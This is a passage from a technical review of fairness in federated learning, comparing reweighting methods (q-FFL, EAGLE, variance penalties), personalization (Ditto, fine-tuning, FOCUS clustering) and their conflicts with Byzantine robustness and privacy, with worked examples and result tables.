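| 0.1 | 81.1% | 22.1% | 100.0% | 26 points |
| 1 | 79.0% | 31.1% | 100.0% | 22 points |
| 2 | 74.7% | 32.2% | 99.9% | 20 points |
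| 5 | 67.2% | 30.0% | 94.3% | 19 points |

As q rises from 2 to 5, client accuracies become more uniform, but the average falls by more than seven points and the worst-served clients gain nothing. Researchers call this levelling down. Choosing q by standard deviation alone would select the worst model in the table for most clients, which is a good reason to report worst-10% accuracy alongside any measure of spread.

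If clients differ only by chance, no value of q should help. Li and colleagues checked this with synthetic IID data for 100 clients. Accuracy for the worst-served 10% of clients was 70.9% at q = 0 and 70.3% at q = 1. On two non-IID versions of the same task, q = 1 raised accuracy for the worst-served 10% by six or seven percentage points and left average accuracy almost unchanged.

The best q depends on the dataset, and each value needs its own training run. Li and colleagues suggest training with several values at once and letting each client keep the resulting model that does best on its validation data. On the vehicle data, this gave a worst-10% accuracy of 70.0%, about the same as q = 5 alone, without the small drop in accuracy for the best-served sensors. However, it requires more computation and communication in every round, and the clients no longer share one model.

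FeDABoost, from Kasthuri Arachchige, Boeva and Abghari, reweights both clients and the examples within them. A client that does badly trains with a focal loss, which gives more weight to examples that the model classifies poorly. But when the server averages the models, it gives more weight to clients with low error rates, on the grounds that their updates are more reliable. This is the opposite of q-FFL, so any benefit for badly served clients must come from their local training.

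### Removing conflicts between updates

Other methods look at the direction of the clients' updates. FedFV, from 2021, compares the updates in pairs. If the updates g_i and g_j point in partly opposite directions, so that g_i · g_j is negative, it removes the conflicting part of g_i:

g_i ← g_i − (g_i · g_j / ‖g_j‖²) g_j

FedFV orders these corrections by the clients' losses, which favours the updates of clients with high losses. It also keeps recent updates from clients missing from the current round and corrects for conflicts with them. This matters when only a few clients take part in each round.

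FedMGDA+, from 2022, treats each client's loss as a separate objective. It weights the clients' updates to make their combination as short as possible. If the shortest combination is not zero, a small enough step along it lowers every client's loss. If it is zero, the model is Pareto-stationary, meaning some weighted average of the clients' gradients is zero and no small step can help everyone. "Federated Learning Meets Multi-Objective Optimization" describes FedMGDA+ as reaching such models without sacrificing any client's performance.

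This protects clients from harmful steps but does not make the final model fair. In the ten-client example, every w between 0 and 1 is Pareto-stationary, including the FedAvg solution at 0.1 and the minimax solution at 0.5. A method that starts at w = −1 and accepts only steps that make no client worse off stops at w = 0, where the nine similar clients have reached their optimum. The tenth client then has a loss of 1.00, compared with 0.81 under FedAvg. FedMGDA+ can avoid this by keeping its weights close to the ordinary ones, but then its steps are no longer guaranteed to help every client.

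### Penalties for differences between clients

The most direct way to make losses uniform is to add their variance to the training objective:

F(w) + (λ/2) × (variance of the client losses)

where F is the average loss over clients with equal weights, and λ is now the strength of the penalty. q-FFL with q = 1 is closely related. The mean of the squared losses equals the square of the mean loss plus the variance, so with equal client weights, q = 1 minimises half the sum of those two terms. Li and colleagues use this to prove that the variance of the training losses at the minimum for q = 1 is no higher than at the minimum for q = 0. The proof covers exact minima and training losses, so it does not guarantee more uniform accuracy on new data.

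There is an important difference in how the two methods treat well-served clients. The gradient of the variance-penalised objective gives client k a weight proportional to

1 + λ(F_k(w) − F(w))

This weight is negative if a client's loss is more than 1/λ below the average. Training then pushes the model towards a higher loss for that client. In q-FFL and minimax training, no client's weight can be negative. These methods may give little or no weight to a well-served client, but they never push the model away from that client's optimum just to make losses more uniform.

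Kharaghani and colleagues compared two kinds of variance penalty in 2025. FairLoss uses the variance of the losses, which other researchers had proposed before. FairGrad, their own method, penalises differences between the clients' gradients:

F(w) + (γ/2) × (average over clients of ‖∇F_k(w) − ∇F(w)‖²)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. A client cannot compute either penalty by itself, because it does not know the current average over all clients. FairLoss and FairGrad therefore use the average from the previous round. FairLoss* and FairGrad*, the exact versions, use the current average but need an extra exchange with the server in every round. For FairLoss, the approximation changes the value of the objective by λ/2 times the squared change in average loss since the last round, so the error disappears as training settles.

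They tested these methods on four image datasets with label skew:

| Dataset | Clients |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs) | 100 |

Each dataset had three degrees of skew, with Dirichlet parameters of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The other methods in the comparison were q-FFL, FedAvg and AAggFF. In AAggFF, the server chooses client weights during training but does not change the local loss. Kharaghani and colleagues report that the variance penalties generally beat FedAvg and AAggFF in both fairness and overall performance, and that the two versions of FairGrad did particularly well. Their definition of fairness compares the spread of accuracy only among models whose average loss is within a fixed tolerance of the best, which guards against levelling down.

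Penalising differences between clients' gradients does not guarantee more equal performance. In the ten-client example, client k's gradient is 2(w − c_k), so the difference between any two clients' gradients does not depend on w. The penalty is therefore constant, and FairGrad would leave the model at w = 0.1 however large γ is. In a neural network, the differences do vary with the parameters, and the penalty can lead training to regions where the clients' gradients agree more. That would naturally improve average accuracy, and may in some cases also make accuracy more equal.

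Kharaghani and colleagues also prove that with IID clients, neither penalty moves the optimum in expectation. More generally, a penalty leaves a minimum of the average loss in place if all clients have the same loss or the same gradient there. For FairLoss with convex client losses, they prove that the variance is no higher at the new optimum than at the old one.

### EAGLE and equal loss gaps

EAGLE, the method that Erraji and colleagues published in 2026, penalises differences in loss gaps instead of losses. Before federated training starts, each client trains its own model and estimates its local-only loss. The rest works much like FedAvg with equal client weights:

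1. Each client computes its loss gap r_k for the model it has received, and sends it to the server with its trained model.
2. The server averages the trained models.
3. The server gives client k the weight 1 + 4λ(r_k − the average gap of the other clients).
4. In the next round, the client multiplies its local gradients by this weight.

If the weights stay fixed for a whole round, clients don't have to communicate after every local step. Changes in the weights can make training unstable because they act like changes in the learning rate, so Erraji and colleagues rescale the weights to keep their overall size constant.

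In the ten-client example, every client's local-only loss is zero, so each client's gap equals its loss. EAGLE's objective has its minimum at w = 0.28 for λ = 1 and at w = 0.42 for λ = 5. If noisy labels add 1 to one client's loss, these minima stay at the same w, as long as the client's local-only loss includes the same noise. This is EAGLE's main advantage over q-FFL and minimax training.

But its weights can be negative. For λ = 1, a client gets a negative weight if its gap is more than 0.25 below the average of the others. The results on clean and ambiguous digits suggest what effect negative weights can have. In that experiment, five clients held different shares of ambiguous images, and the model was a small convolutional network.

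| Method | Gap of the client that gains least | Gap of the client that gains most | Accuracy | Variance of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.08 | −0.88 | 88.9% | 0.081 |
| EAGLE, λ = 0.3 | −0.10 | −0.90 | 89.7% | 0.086 |
| EAGLE, λ = 1 | 0.00 | −0.51 | 84.3% | 0.034 |
| EAGLE, λ = 3 | +0.32 | +0.14 | 81.8% | 0.005 |

With λ = 0.3, both clients in the table do slightly better than under FedAvg, but the gaps are no more equal. With λ = 1, the variance falls by more than half, but both ends of the range get worse. On this dataset, EAGLE made the gaps more equal only by reducing clients' benefits, without helping the client that gained least.

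EMNIST with strong label skew (α = 0.1) is a better test of the method. With a convolutional network and ten clients, the largest gap was +0.29 with FedAvg, +0.14 with minimax training, +0.10 with q-FFL at q = 1, and +0.06 with EAGLE at λ = 1. EAGLE and FedAvg both had a balanced accuracy of 84.4%. FedAvg's largest gap varied by 0.20 between the four runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but EAGLE also reduced the variance of the gaps from 0.047 to 0.013. With a linear classifier, EAGLE reduced the largest gap only from +0.11 to +0.07, well within the variation between runs.

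Stronger penalties did not help the worst-off client here either. With the convolutional network, the largest gap was +0.19 at λ = 5, three times as large as at λ = 1. Erraji and colleagues acknowledge that EAGLE levels clients down if λ is too high. Their theory bounds how much EAGLE can raise the average loss. This bound grows with λ² and with the square of the largest possible difference between two clients' gaps.

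On a nearly IID split of EMNIST, where clients' gaps differ only by chance, EAGLE with λ = 5 reduced the variance of the gaps from 0.015 under FedAvg to 0.013, but accuracy fell from 84.5% to 69.0%. Kharaghani and colleagues showed that variance penalties do not move the optimum for IID clients, but this holds only in expectation, and real clients' estimated gaps always differ somewhat. Unstable training may also have contributed to the drop in accuracy.

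Erraji and colleagues recognise that EAGLE works better for a few institutions with plenty of data than for phones, because it needs reliable estimates of the local-only losses and requires every client to take part in every round.

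## Giving clients different models

Reweighting can only choose between trade-offs, because moving a single model closer to one client's optimum usually moves it away from another's. Personalization lets clients use different models. In the ten-client example, each client could then use its own best value and have a loss of zero. A real client, however, has to learn its best model from its own examples. Personalized models lie between the two options that *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020) describes. A shared model learns from a lot of data but fits unusual clients badly, while a local-only model fits the client's distribution but has too little data to generalise well.

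### Fine-tuning the shared model

The simplest method is fine-tuning, in which each client trains the finished federated model further on its own data. After fine-tuning, hardly any of Yu and colleagues' users were better off with a model trained only on their own data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that fine-tuning is easy to add to the usual federated process, since the server has to send the finished model to every client anyway. Clients don't need to store anything between rounds.

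The number of local steps determines how far a client's model moves from the shared model. Suppose the client's training loss is ½(v − m)², where v is the model's only parameter and m is the value that best fits the client's examples. Each step with a learning rate of 0.1 closes a tenth of the remaining distance to m, so seven steps cover about half of it and 44 steps cover 99%. Too few steps leave an unusual client with a model that doesn't suit it, while too many cause the model of a client with few examples to fit the noise in them.

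Penalising movement away from the shared model can limit overfitting. *Federated Asymptotics* (2021) analyses this penalty for linear regression with more parameters than local examples, and finds that it works better than plain fine-tuning, using the shared model unchanged, or having each client train alone. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) recommends training only the final layer first, then the whole network.

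Fine-tuning remains competitive with more elaborate methods. In *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026), a fine-tuned shared model was more accurate in every setting than several methods that personalize during federated training. The shared model came from the paper's own training method, though, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

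### Ditto

Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ditto*, make the penalty part of the objective. Client k gets its own model v_k, which minimises

F_k(v_k) + (λ/2)‖v_k − w‖²

where w is the shared model. With λ = 0 this is local-only training, and as λ grows, v_k approaches w. FedProx uses the same penalty to limit drift while training one shared model, whereas in Ditto each client keeps the model that the penalty produces.

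A round works as follows:

1. The server sends w to the chosen clients.
2. Each client trains a copy of w on its own data, as in FedAvg.
3. It also takes a few steps on its personal model: v_k ← v_k − η(∇F_k(v_k) + λ(v_k − w)).
4. It sends back the change to its copy of w and keeps v_k.
5. The server averages the changes to get the next w.

The server never averages the personal models, so the shared model is the same one FedAvg would produce, and the clients send no extra data. But each client must store v_k until the server next chooses it, and a phone that rarely takes part makes few updates to its personal model. A client can instead wait for the final w and then minimise the same objective, which amounts to fine-tuning with a penalty. For strongly convex losses, both methods lead to the same model.

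### How close a client should stay to the shared model

In Donahue and Kleinberg's estimation problem, each client estimates its own true mean from n noisy samples. If its local loss is ½(v − m)², with m the mean of its samples, Ditto's solution is a weighted average:

v = (m + λw)/(1 + λ)

Let μ_e again be the noise variance of one sample, and let d be the distance between the client's true mean and w. Treating w as fixed, the client's expected squared error is

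(μ_e/n + λ²d²) / (1 + λ)²

The first term in the numerator comes from noise in the client's samples, and the second from the pull towards a model that doesn't quite suit it. The error is lowest at

λ = μ_e/(n d²)

A client should therefore stay closer to the shared model if it has little data, and move further from it if its data is unusual. The table uses μ_e = 10.

| Samples | Distance d | Best λ | Error alone | Error with shared model | Error with Ditto |
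|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 0.10 |

No client knows its d, so Li, Hu and colleagues' theorem uses an average instead, σ², which is the variance of the true means between clients. This gives λ = μ_e/(nσ²). They prove that if all clients have the same amount of data, this λ minimises both the expected error and the variance of the errors across clients, so accuracy and uniformity do not conflict in this model.

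However, the average is a poor guide for an unusual client. With σ² = 1, both clients with five samples would use λ = 2. The typical one would have an error of 0.33, but the unusual one would have an error of 2.00, no better than training alone. It would be hard to tell from the unusual client's data that it is unusual, because the noise in its sample mean has a standard deviation of 1.4.

Li, Hu and colleagues let each client choose λ from 0.1, 1 and 2 in their experiments without attackers. Each client based the choice on its validation data, which was 8% of its examples. Clients with fewer than four validation examples, or fewer than about 50 examples in total, used λ = 1 no matter how much their data differed from other clients' data.

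### Ditto's results without attackers

The table gives average accuracy across clients, with the standard deviation between clients in brackets, in percentage points. TERM, a successor to q-FFL, also trains a single model with more weight on high losses. In the last row, the Ditto figure is the best result from three fixed values of λ.

| Dataset | Clients | Shared model | TERM | Local-only | Ditto |
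|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sensors | 23 | 86.6% (16) | 87.0% (8) | 83.6% (7) | 87.2% (5) |
| FEMNIST, one writer per client | 205 | 80.4% (11) | 80.9% (11) | 62.8% (15) | 83.4% (9) |
| Fashion MNIST, 5 of 10 classes per client | 500 | 91.1% (8) | 90.9% (7) | 87.6% (10) | 94.3% (6) |
| CelebA, one celebrity per client | 515 | 91.1% (19) | 90.5% (17) | 69.2% (27) | 91.1% (16) |
| FEMNIST, 5 of 62 classes per client | 100 | 72.0% (24) | 71.6% (22) | 91.5% (18) | 94.8% (10) |

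The sensors again give the clearest evidence of a real improvement. Ditto cut the standard deviation from 16 points to 5 without lowering the average. With 23 sensors, a standard deviation that small means none can have an accuracy below about 60%. But TERM had already halved the spread with a single model, so much of the improvement did not require personalization.

The CelebA figures are weak evidence about fairness because the dataset has only about 20 photographs per person, with about four of those for testing. At 91% accuracy, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 points in accuracy between people, so most of the measured spread is probably noise under both the shared model and Ditto.

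Plain fine-tuning did nearly as well as Ditto on the three datasets where the two are easiest to compare. It reached 81.5% on FEMNIST divided by writer, 91.2% on CelebA and 94.8% on the skewed FEMNIST. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from local training that starts from a good shared model, and less from Ditto's particular algorithm.

### What label-skewed tests reward

The largest improvement in the table, from 72.0% to 94.8%, is also the hardest to interpret. FEMNIST has 62 classes, including the digit 0 and the letters O and o, which look much the same in many people's handwriting. A client that has only one of the three can label these images correctly by elimination. Local training quickly teaches a model which five classes the client has, which removes 57 possible wrong answers even if the model gets no better at recognising shapes.

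This would benefit the client if its future images came from the same five classes, but it does not require a personalized network. The client could keep the shared model and use Bayes' rule to adjust its predicted probabilities for the local class proportions. Using this adjusted model as a baseline would show how much of the 23-point gain came from class proportions alone. Li, Hu and colleagues did not report such a baseline.

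In the extreme case, a client has only one class, and a model that always predicts that class is always right on the client's own data. To avoid rewarding such a model, Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, test each client's model on all clients' test data. They compute F1 scores only for the classes that the client has, but count it as an error when the model wrongly assigns one of these classes to another client's example. With five equally common classes, a model that always predicts the same class finds every example of it, but only a fifth of its predictions are right, so its F1 score falls from 1 to 0.33.

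In *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), a paper on recognising people's activities, fine-tuned models were more than 80% accurate on their own clients' data but only 55% to 70% accurate on a common test set. The shared model was 81% accurate on that test set.

### FOCUS: one model per group

If several clients are unusual in the same way, they can share a model that suits them all. Clustering methods divide the clients into groups and train one model per group, so a small client can still learn from others like it. Chu and colleagues' method, FOCUS, finds the groups during training. The server keeps M models, and each client k has a membership weight π_km for each model m. Each client's weights start at 1/M and always add up to 1.

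1. The server sends all M models to the clients.
2. Each client measures the loss of every model on its own data. It multiplies π_km by e^(−loss of model m) and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
3. Each client trains all M models locally.
4. For each m, the server averages the returned versions of model m, weighting client k by π_km.

Suppose a client has losses of 0.2 and 1.2 on two models. Its membership weights change from 0.50 each to 0.73 and 0.27 after one round. If the losses stayed the same, the first weight would be 0.88 after two rounds and 0.99 after five. To make a prediction, the client averages the models' predicted probabilities using these weights. With this method, every client has to download, train and upload M models instead of one.

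Chu and colleagues prove that the memberships converge to the right groups if the groups are well separated and each model starts closer to its own group than to any other. They also compare the fairness of FOCUS and FedAvg when one client differs from all the rest, measuring unfairness by the largest difference in excess risk between clients. For linear regression with K clients, if the others are all alike, FedAvg's unfairness is at least

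δ²R²(K − 2)/K

where δ² is the variance of the inputs and R is the distance between the odd client's best parameters and everyone else's. With K = 10 and R = δ = 1, the bound is 0.8, which is exactly the difference between 0.81 and 0.01 in the ten-client example. With two groups, FOCUS has an unfairness of at most δ²r², where r is the largest distance between a similar client's best parameters and their common centre. If the nine clients are identical, this is zero.

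A second theorem extends the comparison to other smooth, strongly convex losses, but its printed lower bound for FedAvg is too high. When the other clients are identical, the bound is (1 − 1/K − κ/K²)R, where R is now the odd client's excess risk at the others' optimum and κ limits the ratio between the losses' greatest and least curvature. In the ten-client example, κ = 1 and R = 1, so the bound is 0.89, but the true difference is 0.80. The proof supports κ/K instead of κ/K², which gives 0.80. FedAvg is still less fair than clustering when the odd client is very different, but the corrected guarantee needs more than 1 + κ clients, whereas Chu and colleagues require only √κ.

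Both theorems also assume that the odd client, alone in its group, learns its optimum perfectly, which it would not do with few examples. If it trained alone and had to estimate its optimum from n samples with a noise variance of 10, its expected excess risk would be 10/n. With 12 or fewer samples, that is more than the 0.81 it would have with the shared model.

### Results of FOCUS

Chu and colleagues tested FOCUS on ten clients whose data formed groups by design. In the digit test, they rotated two clients' images by 90 degrees and a third client's by 180 degrees. In the CIFAR-10 test, they rotated three clients' photographs by 180 degrees. In a third test, seven clients had restaurant reviews and three had film reviews.

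| Test and measure | FedAvg | Ditto | FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: average accuracy | 92.9% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Digits: largest client loss | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Digits: largest difference in excess risk | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Photographs: average accuracy | 65.4% | 65.7% | 68.8% |
| Photographs: largest client loss | 3.28 | 3.05 | 1.29 |
| Photographs: largest difference in excess risk | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
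| Reviews: average accuracy | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Reviews: largest client loss | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Reviews: largest difference in excess risk | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On images, FOCUS reduced the largest client loss by more than half and raised average accuracy. On reviews, a single model trained with q-FFL (q = 1) did about as well as FOCUS, with a largest client loss of 0.25 and 93.8% accuracy, so separate models were hardly necessary there. The number of models did not have to match the number of groups exactly, since two or four models for the three groups of digits gave almost the same results as three.

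These tests suit clustering because rotation creates clear groups, and the clients within each group have the same task. Under Dirichlet label skew, however, every client has a different mix of classes, so there may be no natural boundaries between groups.

### The worst-served clients in recent comparisons

In *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes*, Dehghanpour, Noori and colleagues (2026) tested personalized and clustered methods under both label skew and rotation. They gave CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images to 20 clients in 11 settings and reported accuracy for the average client, the worst client and the worst 20%. Their baseline shared most of the network but gave each client a private final layer, so it could already adapt to local class proportions.

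FedBABU, which trains the shared layers first and then fine-tunes for each client, had an average accuracy of 87.6%, but only 55.3% for its worst-served client. IFCA, a clustering method that assigns each client entirely to the group model with the lowest loss on its data, did worse than the baseline for the worst client. Its effect on average accuracy depended on the kind of skew. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, IFCA gained six points on rotated images, but under label skew its results ranged from a loss of one point to a gain of four. Dehghanpour and colleagues' own method, which groups clients by their final layers and gives each client a mixture of the groups' other layers, had the highest worst-client accuracy, averaged over the settings.

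*Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) also finds that hard clustering gives uneven accuracy across clients. On the FedISIC skin images, the standard deviation of client accuracy, calculated from the paper's Jain's index values, was 24% of the mean for FedAvg, 23% for Ditto and 38% for IFCA. On Kvasir, a set of images from inside the digestive tract, FedAvg's accuracies were the most even of all the methods, at 3%, compared with 8% for Ditto and 27% for IFCA. Personalization does not always make accuracy more uniform, because clients differ in how much they can gain from it.

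Average accuracy can also fail to show that some clients do poorly with personalization. In *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025), APFL, which mixes a shared and a local model, had about the same average accuracy as FedAvg on MNIST with label and quantity skew, but many more clients were still below 95% with APFL after 100 rounds.

### A client with twenty examples

Naseer and colleagues tested Ditto on clients with very little data. They split 20,000 texts among ten clients with α = 0.1, which typically left the smallest with about twenty training examples and the largest with several thousand. The clients adapted a pretrained language model by training a small number of added parameters and a final layer.

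Ditto's score for the worst-served client was only 4% to 12% of the way from local-only training's score to FedAvg's. Varying λ from 0.1 to 10 changed the F1 score by less than 0.05. Naseer and colleagues conclude that personalization can do little for a client with so few examples.

Lack of data explains why a local model is poor, but not why a strong penalty failed to bring the personal model close to the shared one. The personal model may have trained too little. With batches of 32, a client with twenty examples takes one step per epoch, so its personal model would get about 30 steps over 30 rounds of one epoch each. A few steps of fine-tuning from the finished shared model might have worked better, but this was not among the five methods compared. The test also penalises models for claiming other clients' examples, and a personal model has little chance to learn to avoid this.

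The choice of pretrained model made more difference to the worst-served client. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the better a model predicted the words of the target texts, the more that client tended to gain over a small network trained from scratch (rank correlation 0.87). For a client with almost no data, improving the shared starting model may therefore be more useful than personalizing that model.

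### Clients that join later or change

A client that joins after training can fine-tune the shared model if it has labelled examples. The model with the lowest average loss is not always the best starting point. *FedAvg with Fine Tuning* (2022) compares FedAvg with two local steps per round to training with one local step per round, on regression tasks that share an underlying structure. One-step training converged to a stationary point of the average loss and FedAvg did not, but the FedAvg model performed better after fine-tuning on a new client's examples. The local steps had helped it learn the structure the tasks share, so some of the drift that harms a shared model can be useful for personalization.

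With FOCUS, a new client starts with equal weights on the group models, measures each model's loss, and updates the weights once. If two models' losses differ by 1, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27. An existing client with the same losses would have moved almost entirely to the better model over many rounds. The new client could repeat the update, but with only a few examples it might settle on the wrong group. Without labelled examples, it cannot use either method.

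A client's future data may also differ from the data its model was trained on. For the earlier client with 90% cats and 10% dogs, its own model classifies 98% of cats and 20% of dogs correctly, while the shared model classifies 80% of each correctly. The client's own model is more accurate only while cats make up more than 77% of its images. If the proportions reversed, its own model's accuracy would fall to 28%, while the shared model's would remain 80%. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on last year's patients faces the same risk when a new disease appears.

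*Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) finds that two existing methods improved local accuracy but substantially weakened recognition beyond the client's own class mix, even when only the final layer changed. The paper's proposed method keeps the shared features and adjusts only the average features of each class, relying more on local evidence when there is more of it. On one dataset, this raised local accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and improved all four other measures. Keeping a copy of the shared model is a simpler safeguard, but the client still has to detect that its data have changed.

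### A client that fits no group

Clustering helps a client least when no other client has similar data, because that client's model is then trained only on its own data. In one version of the rotated-photograph test, Chu and colleagues rotated the images of just one client. FOCUS reduced the largest difference in excess risk from 2.46 to 1.17. When three clients had rotated images, the largest difference under FOCUS was 0.36.

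Other clients may belong partly to several groups. In another test, Chu and colleagues gave each client 80% of its digits from one rotation and 10% from each of two others. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 81.4%, and the largest difference in excess risk rose from 0.09 to 0.45. Assigning each client to a single group gave nearly the same results, 81.2% and 0.46, so membership weights helped little here, although they are meant for such clients.

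Dividing clients into groups also divides the data on people who are rare everywhere. *Enhancing Group Fairness in Federated Learning through Personalization* (Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh, 2024) describes an employment-prediction experiment in which most US states had few non-white people with positive labels. Clustering the states gave slightly larger gaps between racial groups than FedAvg did, because each cluster's model learned from fewer of these people.

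## Conflicts with attack resistance and privacy

Most methods for helping badly served clients assume that every client is honest and that the server can use whatever they send. But a hospital's scanner may be faulty, a phone may carry malware, and a company may have promised its users that nobody will see their individual updates. Defences against faulty or malicious clients and protections for privacy both limit how far one client can move the model, but a client with rare data often needs to move it further than the others.

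### Why rare data and bad data look alike

A corrupted client, often called Byzantine, sends harmful updates through a fault or on purpose. The server can't inspect any client's data, so it has to judge clients by their updates. An update shows which way local training moved the parameters and how far, but not why.

Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, show the problem with six honest clients and a very simple task. Half of each client's examples are of one input shared by all six. The other half are of a second input for five clients and a third input for the sixth. With plain averaging, the model is right for everyone. With either of two standard defences, the server removes the sixth client's updates as suspicious. Accuracy for that client falls to 50%, while accuracy over all the data is still 92%.

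They also argue that no defence based only on spotting unusual updates can both accept all such clients and reject all attacks. If the correct answer for the rare input were the opposite one, the sixth client's update would be an attack but would look exactly the same, so the defence would have to make the same decision in both cases. The argument is sound, but it doesn't apply to a server that has other evidence of the right answer, such as a few labelled examples of its own.

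Going without a defence can also be unfair, because an attacker can target fairness directly. In one test on CIFAR-10, Rance and Svoboda let one client in ten try to make the model accurate on two classes and inaccurate on the other eight. With no defence, the accuracy gap between the two sets of classes grew by 85 points. The two standard defences held the increase to about six points, but overall accuracy under attack was still only about 63%.

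### What robust averaging does to an unusual client

Robust averaging replaces the weighted mean with a rule that a few extreme updates can't move far. There are several common versions:

- The median takes the middle value of each parameter.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
- Krum keeps only the update that is closest to its nearest neighbours.
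- Clipping shortens every update that is longer than a set limit.

Suppose five clients each send an update for a single parameter. Four send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The fifth is honest but has unusual data, and sends 6.0.

| Rule | Result | Result if the fifth client had sent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean (one value dropped at each end) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
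| Mean after clipping at 2 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

The median is a good defence because it would still be 1.00 if the fifth client had sent 600. For the same reason, an honest client has no more influence on the median when it needs a large change than when it needs a small one. In the earlier example with ten clients, the nine similar ones always supply the middle value, so the model settles at their optimum, as it would without the tenth.

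Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured which hospitals such defences disadvantage when nobody is attacking. The study compared FedAvg with seven robust rules in three medical federations of four to six clients. On heart-disease data, the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 30 training patients, had the most unusual updates. The robust rules gave it between 49% and 66% of the influence it would have had in an unweighted mean. On skin images, the largest centre had the most unusual updates. The median cut its influence to 48% of an equal share, and overall accuracy (with all classes weighted equally) fell from 49.6% to 44.3%. A related rule, the geometric median, raised the smallest centre's accuracy from 76.6% to 91.3%.

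Robust rules give less weight to unusual clients, whether or not those clients are small. This does not always harm the worst-served client. On the heart data, using the median raised the lowest accuracy at any hospital from 66.6% to 69.8%.

Weighting the median by dataset size can be much worse. One centre holds 53.4% of the skin images, so the weighted median is always that centre's update, and the other five have practically no influence. Accuracy at the second-largest centre fell to 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under size-weighted FedAvg.

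The conflict nearly disappeared with centred clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the average away from a reference point. Without attackers, the worst-served hospital scored within 0.3 points of its result under the unweighted mean in two federations, and four points higher in the third. Malkani had set the limit close to the typical distance of honest updates, so it rarely shortened them by much. When the largest client attacked, the attack itself caused a loss of at most 2.9 points on the heart and skin data, but 8.7 on the breast cancer data. All the trained models were linear, so the results may not hold for full neural networks.

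### Fair objectives under corrupted clients

Fair objectives have the opposite weakness. Both q-FFL and minimax training give extra weight to clients with noisy labels and to corrupted clients, because their losses are high. Suppose nine honest clients each have a loss of 0.2 and a corrupted one has a loss of 2.0. The corrupted client gets 10% of the weight in an ordinary average, 53% in q-FFL with q = 1, 92% with q = 2, and all of it in minimax training.

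Li, Hu and colleagues tested this in the Ditto paper by corrupting a random subset of clients and measuring average accuracy on the honest ones. In one attack, the corrupted clients trained on random labels. In another, they scaled up harmful updates to dominate the average. TERM is again the fair method with a single model.

| Dataset and corrupted clients | FedAvg | TERM | Local-only | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
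| Fashion MNIST, none | 91.1% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| 20% with random labels | 89.7% | 75.1% | 87.4% | 94.4% |
| 50% with random labels | 85.5% | 63.7% | 87.6% | 93.7% |
| 20% with scaled updates | 55.1% | 60.1% | 87.4% | 90.2% |
| FEMNIST, none | 80.4% | 80.9% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| 20% with random labels | 77.3% | 63.6% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| 50% with random labels | 72.7% | 56.2% | 62.7% | 76.2% |
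| 20% with scaled updates | 31.4% | 29.9% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

When a fifth of the clients had random labels, FedAvg's accuracy fell by one to three points and TERM's fell by 16 or 17. TERM also became less fair than FedAvg on Fashion MNIST, where the standard deviation of accuracy between honest clients rose from 7 to 12 points under TERM and stayed at 8 under FedAvg. Stronger fairness settings lowered TERM's accuracy further.

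Li, Hu and colleagues then trained single models with robust rules, including the median, Krum and clipping, and gave the server the expected number of corrupted clients when a rule required it. Some rules raised average accuracy but made it less even across honest clients than FedAvg did. Others failed to raise it because the honest clients' updates already differed so much. The two sets of results are good evidence that fairness and robustness conflict when all clients share one model, at least for these methods.

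Their proposed solution is personalization. In Ditto, a penalty of strength λ ties each client's own model to the shared one, so a client can move away from a shared model that attackers have damaged. For the estimation problem with K clients, they derive the best λ when K_a of the clients are attackers:

λ = (μ_e/n) × K / (Kσ² + (K_a/(K − 1))(σ_a² − σ²))

As before, μ_e is the noise variance of one sample and σ² is the variance of the honest clients' true means. The attackers' means have a larger variance, σ_a². With ten clients, five samples each, μ_e = 10 and σ² = 1, the best λ is 2 if every client is honest and 0.63 if two are attackers with σ_a² = 100. With or without attackers, the best λ minimizes both the average error and its spread across honest clients, so fairness and robustness don't conflict in this model.

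The experiments support this, with some reservations. The clients could tell whether an attack was strong, and if so they chose from smaller values of λ, but real clients may not know. As before, a model can also score better on the local Fashion MNIST tests just by learning which five classes a client has. The protection is also limited by the client's own data. With scaled updates on FEMNIST, Ditto did no better than local-only training, which is of little help to a client with twenty examples.

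Personalization and robust averaging can also work together. In another FEMNIST test, 10% of clients sent scaled updates. Accuracy was 69.5% with Ditto alone, 79.5% with clipping and a single model, and 81.3% with Ditto and clipping combined. Clipping provided most of the protection against this attack. When 20% of clients were corrupted, clipping alone failed, but the combination still reached 67.2%.

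### Using the structure of label skew

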